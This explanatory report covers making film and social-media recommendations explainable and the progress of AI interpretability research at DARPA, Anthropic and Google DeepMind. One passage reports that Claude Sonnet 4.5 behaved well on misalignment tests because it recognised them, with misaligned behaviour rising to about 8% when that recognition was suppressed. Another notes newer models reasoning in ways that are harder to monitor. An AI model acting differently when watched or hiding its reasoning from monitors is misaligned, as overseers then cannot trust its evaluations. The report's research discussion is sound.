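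The researchers suspected that users weren't told the new shelf was personal, that a single theme was too narrow, and that most users in the test were new to audiobooks. In the second test, they showed several shelves in the audiobook section of the home page and added a small "Audiobooks for you" line. Compared with shelves chosen by editors, clicks per display rose by 35% and plays per display by 87%, and users interacted with about nine times as many different audiobooks. The place, the audience, the label and the comparison all changed between the tests, so it's unclear which change led to the better result.

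Neither test measured whether listeners understood why Spotify picked the books. If the team had stopped after the first test, a row of informative titles would have lost to a row with almost no information. An honest line about T's length could lose in the same way, and a team trying to meet a viewing-time target would have no reason to keep it.

Musk accompanied the October announcement with a chart of the seconds that users spend on X each day, Tom's Guide reported. A team judged by that measure would struggle to justify months of work on a line of explanation that helps people leave sooner. The film service can measure explanations separately, for example by the share of viewers who manage to get fewer films like T, and accept a stated loss of viewing time in exchange. Someone with authority over both measures has to agree to that before the test, because afterwards everyone will focus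 on the lost viewing time.

### Instagram's controls

Instagram has let users adjust their recommendations instead of explaining them. Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025) reported that "Your Algorithm" launched in the United States on 10 December 2025. The feature shows users a summary of their main interests and lets them type in topics for their short-video feed. They can also remove topics, ask to see less of something and tap an interest to see examples of matching videos.

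Instagram's Reels controls seem to work at least roughly. An Engadget reporter was surprised at how quickly the feed adjusted, though Instagram had tagged a skiing clip as snowboarding (*Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*). Users cannot ask for fewer ads.

In October 2026 Meta, which owns both apps, extended the idea to Facebook. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) describes how users can say in their own words what they want more or less of, and recommendations change in the same session. After someone taps "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they disliked, without explaining why it showed the post.

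Controls are easier to deliver than explanations because several of the causes of delay above don't apply to them. The service doesn't need to reconstruct a past ranking, and a new model can take the same typed request. The request reveals nothing about other users or the ranking formula. It also gives the recommender more information about the user, which helps engagement.

But the list of interests can itself be unfaithful to the system. A user who removes "snowboarding" may still see snowboarding videos, as can happen when a user deletes a tag under China's rules. Meta could check this by removing a topic for a random group of users and comparing how often it appears in their feeds and in other people's. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* expresses doubt, saying the feature gives people "at least the illusion" of influence.

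### A realistic order of delivery

The table gives an order for the film service. The estimates are rough and assume a team of about five engineers who can already rerun the recommender on a stored history.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Record the source, scores, rules and model version behind every item shown | 1 to 2 months | Estimate |
| Label impersonal recommendations, such as "Popular this week" or "New" | 1 month | Estimate |
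| Offer topic controls | About 3 months from first limited test to all English-speaking users | Instagram, October 2025 to January 2026 |
| Give reasons on request, from a template, after rerunning every stage | 3 to 6 months | Estimate |
| Test those reasons on users with tasks | 2 to 3 months | Estimate |
| Put reasons on the home screen with a trained explainer | 6 to 12 months | Estimate |
| Commission an outside audit | 5 months, for nine person-months of work | The replication of earlier TikTok audits |

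The three months for Instagram don't include work done before the first test, so building controls from nothing would take longer. Facebook got its version about a year after Instagram's first test. Meta made most of the changes the Dutch court ordered in about half the shortest time it had predicted, which suggests that a company's forecast can be too long when it is resisting the change.

The steps for recording, on-request explanations, user tests and the home screen depend on each other and together take 12 to 23 months. Labels and controls can be added in parallel. Recording comes first because nobody can check a reason without knowing what the system did. Text from a language model can wait until the templates have passed their tests, since fluent wording would make a wrong reason harder to notice.

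The service should measure how many on-request reasons pass the deletion test before deciding whether to build the trained explainer. Many may fail, since in the removal tests even SPINRec's two highest-ranked films usually did not account for a recommendation. If most reasons fail, a faster explainer will produce the same failures with less computation, and the service should keep the labels and controls and print a personal reason only where one film made the difference.

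## How long explanation research takes and what it forecasts

The film service could finish its longest chain of steps in one to two years, partly because it needs to explain only one recommender. Researchers seeking methods for AI systems in general have set longer schedules, and two leading teams have since changed their goals.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a four-year effort by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Dario Amodei, the head of Claude's developer Anthropic, contains two forecasts about interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains a change of plan by Google DeepMind's researchers, and Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains one by Anthropic's team.

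| Programme | Goal | Promised date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 2017 | Users who "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems | 2021 | Ended on schedule with methods and user studies, but no general solution |
| Anthropic, April 2025 | "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" | "by 2027" | Not reached |
| Amodei's bet on the whole field, April 2025 | "a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI" | "within 5-10 years", so 2030 to 2035 | Too early to judge |
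| Google DeepMind, until 2025 | Complete reverse-engineering of neural networks | None stated | No longer the team's main aim |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Solving specific safety problems | "within ~10 years" | One year in, with some useful results |
| Anthropic, December 2026 | Work that affects AI safety | "either immediately or in the medium term (6 to 18 months)" | Some tools in use; the 18 months end in June 2028 |

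None of these goals has a numerical target, so people can disagree about whether a team has reached it. DARPA could keep to its dates largely because its schedule listed deliverables, such as software toolkits and rounds of evaluation. The teams have moved away from the goals that required understanding a whole network.

### DARPA's four years

DARPA conceived the programme in 2015, called for proposals in 2016 and launched it in May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. The first formal evaluations were in autumn 2018, about three years after DARPA had the idea.

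Several teams worked on methods that recommender researchers also use. Texas A&M trained simple models to imitate neural networks, which is the practice Rudin objects to. Carnegie Mellon refined influence functions, the tool behind FIA, to find the training data that most affected a system's behaviour. Charles River Analytics added and removed human concepts and recorded how the system's output changed. The test problems mostly involved images, video, strategy games and simulated vehicles, so the results are only loosely relevant to recommenders.

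Gunning and Aha argue that only experiments on people can measure whether an explanation works. The evaluation plan compared an opaque system with three versions of the explainable system: one without explanations, one with partial explanations and one with full explanations. Testing the explainable system without explanations separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of changing the model. For example, if people decide correctly 60% of the time with the opaque system, 55% with the explainable system without explanations, and 62% with them, the explanations add 7 points, but the new system is only 2 points better than the old one. Without testing the opaque system, researchers would see only the 7-point gain.

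Besides satisfaction, the planned measures included whether users could predict the system's behaviour in new situations and whether they knew when to reject its advice.

When the programme closed in 2021, its managers reported that users preferred decisions with explanations to decisions without them. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the mental effort of reading an explanation could cancel the benefit. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. The managers also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user.

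Choosing a film is an easy task, so these results suggest that an explanation under a film's poster will seldom improve the choice much. It may help more when the recommendation is bad. Later placebo studies, in which explanations of the wrong case raised people's confidence, show that DARPA's goal of users who "appropriately trust" AI systems is still some way off.

### Anthropic's 2027 goal

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "a goal" of reliable detection by 2027. He also predicted that the field as a whole would get there in five to ten years, which he would "bet strongly" on.

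The target was ambitious given what the tools could do in April 2025. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, they had found about 3% at most.

Amodei also described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several of the other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. A company could measure progress by planting 100 faults and counting how many its tools find. But "most model problems" also includes unplanted faults, which nobody has a list of.

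"By 2027" could mean the start of the year, less than four weeks away, or the end of it. Lindsey says Anthropic's team used to concentrate on "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" and has shifted over the past year towards work with nearer uses. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that turn activations into text are more promising and already support monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic has therefore not reached its goal, and probably won't in the next 13 months. The change of plan may still bring it closer, because detecting a fault doesn't require a full explanation of the model.

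One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Young's hint tests suggest that engineers whose recommender runs on a language model should read its hidden reasoning to find the real cause of a recommendation, but they may find less there in newer models.

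### Google DeepMind's change of plan

Google DeepMind's team wrote in December 2025 that goals such as near-complete reverse-engineering "still feel far out of reach". It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the result to be useful. The researchers felt they had learned little in the first six months.

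Neel Nanda's team learned more from sparse autoencoders when it used them for specific tasks. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

Nanda's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers did not intend) because it had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team calculated the difference between the model's activations for a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted it while the model worked. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers needed only one pair of prompts, and they understood little of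 what was happening inside the model.

The film service could do something similar if it already knows it wants to test "slow dramas". Suppose viewers who mostly watch slow dramas have an average embedding of (0.8, 1.6), and other viewers average (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (0, 1), the same slow-drama direction that the autoencoder had to be trained to find.

Recommender researchers adopted sparse autoencoders late. Their main studies date from 2025 and 2026, when DeepMind's team was already cutting back its work on them. Recommender researchers may repeat that team's detour if they judge autoencoders mainly by reconstruction error or by how sensible the feature names look.

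DeepMind's team now wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that could be useful in two to five. It limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks, after which researchers must find a task that tests whether they have learned something. A year is too short to judge the ten-year forecast, but the Sonnet 4.5 result is the kind of success the team hopes for.

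### Why the research is slow

Researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare theirs with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) likens this situation to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to human emotions, because it ran very many statistical tests without correcting for chance. Attribution methods, sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests can similarly produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

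A recommender team could run the same check by applying its method to an untrained copy of its model. If the method still labels a viewer "likes slow dramas", the label comes from the method or the catalogue, not from anything the model learned. The deletion test has to be read differently, because removing film B may well change an untrained model's ranking. "Because you watched B" would then be a faithful explanation of a worthless recommendation.

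Recommenders do have an advantage, because the team can delete a film and see what happens. But even this test can miss a cause. Suppose the viewer has also watched film B2, which has the same embedding as B. T's lead over R grows from 0.8 to 2.1, and deleting either film leaves T ahead by 0.8. Neither film appears to be a cause when deleted alone, although deleting both would put R first. DeepMind's team describes a harder version of this problem in language models, called self-repair. When researchers switch off one part, other parts compensate, so the experiment understates what that part did.

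Méloux and colleagues suspect that for many questions about networks, the evidence cannot pick out a single answer. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. For the film service, "slow dramas" would have to do better in tests than "films from the 1970s", not just sound right.

Without a correct answer to check against, researchers often discover a method's faults only after others have started using it. In January 2024, Anthropic's team recommended replacing a technique from its previous paper with Ghost Grads, a technique for reviving sparse autoencoder features that never activate. By March, the team's view of Ghost Grads had changed too. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes larger reversals. Different teams mapped the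 features of the same model and got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" turned out to respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to religion.

The work also depends on people's judgement, which is slow and sometimes wrong. For years researchers cited one neuron in an image model as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts, because it responded to both cats and cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, described looking again at pictures seen hundreds of times and realising within seconds that the neuron detects a V shape. Language models can suggest names for features much faster, but Anthropic's test with similar-looking features showed that somebody still has to decide which names to believe.

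Models change while researchers study them. DARPA's teams began with systems that labelled images or played games. DeepMind's team reports that most existing techniques work poorly on today's important cases, which involve large models that use tools and reason at length. Recommenders also change quickly, so researchers who need a year to understand one version may finish after it has been replaced.

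### Could people understand the whole network?

Cammarata gives the most optimistic answer, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *I Can See Everything* (2026). Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Neurons that seem incoherent have often extended one idea in several directions. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

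The argument for fast progress is that understanding accumulates, since each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could mean. Larger models also learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and AI agents can do much of the interpretation. DeepMind's team is more pessimistic about full explanation, but it counts among the field's successes some investigations that are systematic enough for agents to run.

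Mowshowitz considers the finding important but overstated. The apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons being readable rests on figures that are not directly comparable, and several specialists reacted more calmly than people outside the field. Cammarata labels the boldest claim, that this may be most of what full explanation needs, "highly speculative". A recommender's explanation has to report how thousands of neurons combine to rank T above R, which a name for every neuron would not show. Agents would have to test those combinations as well as name the neurons.

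If Cammarata is right, recommenders that run on large language models should be the first that researchers can interpret. Agents could search millions of viewing histories for the pattern that activates a neuron, which no human team could do, and they could analyze the network again after each update. An explanation such as "because you watch slow dramas" could then refer to neurons that researchers had tested.

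Smaller recommenders may be no easier to explain. Anthropic's team tried to explain tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. A network without a hidden layer was fairly easy to understand, but adding one made the problem hard. The team eventually switched to language models. Matrix factorization, whose scores anyone can take apart, also has no hidden layer, whereas neural collaborative filtering does. Cammarata blames much of the confusion in early test models on ordinary, mostly fixable faults. That gives designers of small recommenders some hope, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for a recommender.

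### Are partial tools enough?

Nanda used to hope for full explanation. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summarised the new position as a warning that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The case for partial tools is that they already work. The researchers who corrected the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed a change that worked and a way to check it, without needing to know how the model recognised a test.

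One objection to judging research by practical tests is that nobody can plan a breakthrough by its expected use. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict a theory's benefits before inventing it, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. DeepMind's team does not want ambitious work to stop, but it calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and wants to judge it by the same practical tests.

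On this view, useful explanations for recommenders will arrive soon, without any breakthrough. The deletion test for "because you watched B" already works, even though the model learned from millions of other people. The view is also a reason to try the methods that need the fewest resources first, and to build a trained explainer only if they fail.

Partial tools reveal only what someone thinks to test for. Deleting B shows that B mattered to this viewer, but not that the model also treats everyone who watches late at night as a fan of horror films. Sparse autoencoders may be worth the effort for finding patterns nobody anticipated, since DeepMind's team found them good at this.

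### Does a complete account exist?

Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability who works at Anthropic, has said that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Hyperdimensional's essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) repeats the remark, along with the essayist's own earlier suspicion that neural networks may never be perfectly explainable in a way that satisfies human reason. Training rewards a network for accurate output, not for using concepts that people have words for.

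Some evidence supports this view. DeepMind's team reports that the error left by sparse autoencoders and similar methods "shows no signs of going away". In Anthropic's work on digits, rebuilding the activations accurately took either many active features per image or about as many features as there were images in the data, and an explanation with a separate entry for every example is just a copy of the data. But failed methods are weak evidence that no method could succeed, and Cammarata's V-shaped neuron is a reason not to call something unexplainable too early.

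The argument is stronger for recommenders than their size suggests, because a recommender compresses the habits of millions of people, and many of the patterns it learns may have no name beyond "people who did these things also did that". Consistent with this, Zhang's model of product aspects predicted best when some of its factors stayed hidden. But Spišák and colleagues' linear film recommender lost little accuracy when it used only a few features per viewer, although not all of those features had clear names.

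The unnamed part of the score could still decide which of two closely scored items ranks first. Suppose named tastes give T 3.0 points and R 2.7, and the unnamed part adds 0.4 to T and takes 0.1 from R. T wins by 0.8, as before, but named tastes supply only 0.3 of that lead. "Because you like slow dramas" would then account for less than half of T's lead, and the service should say "partly".

Cammarata's optimism implies that the unexplained part of the network will shrink as researchers and agents name more features, while Olah's remark suggests that much of it will remain. A service can track this in its own model by scoring the catalogue after each retraining with only the features that have passed their tests, and recording how often the top film is the same as the full model's.
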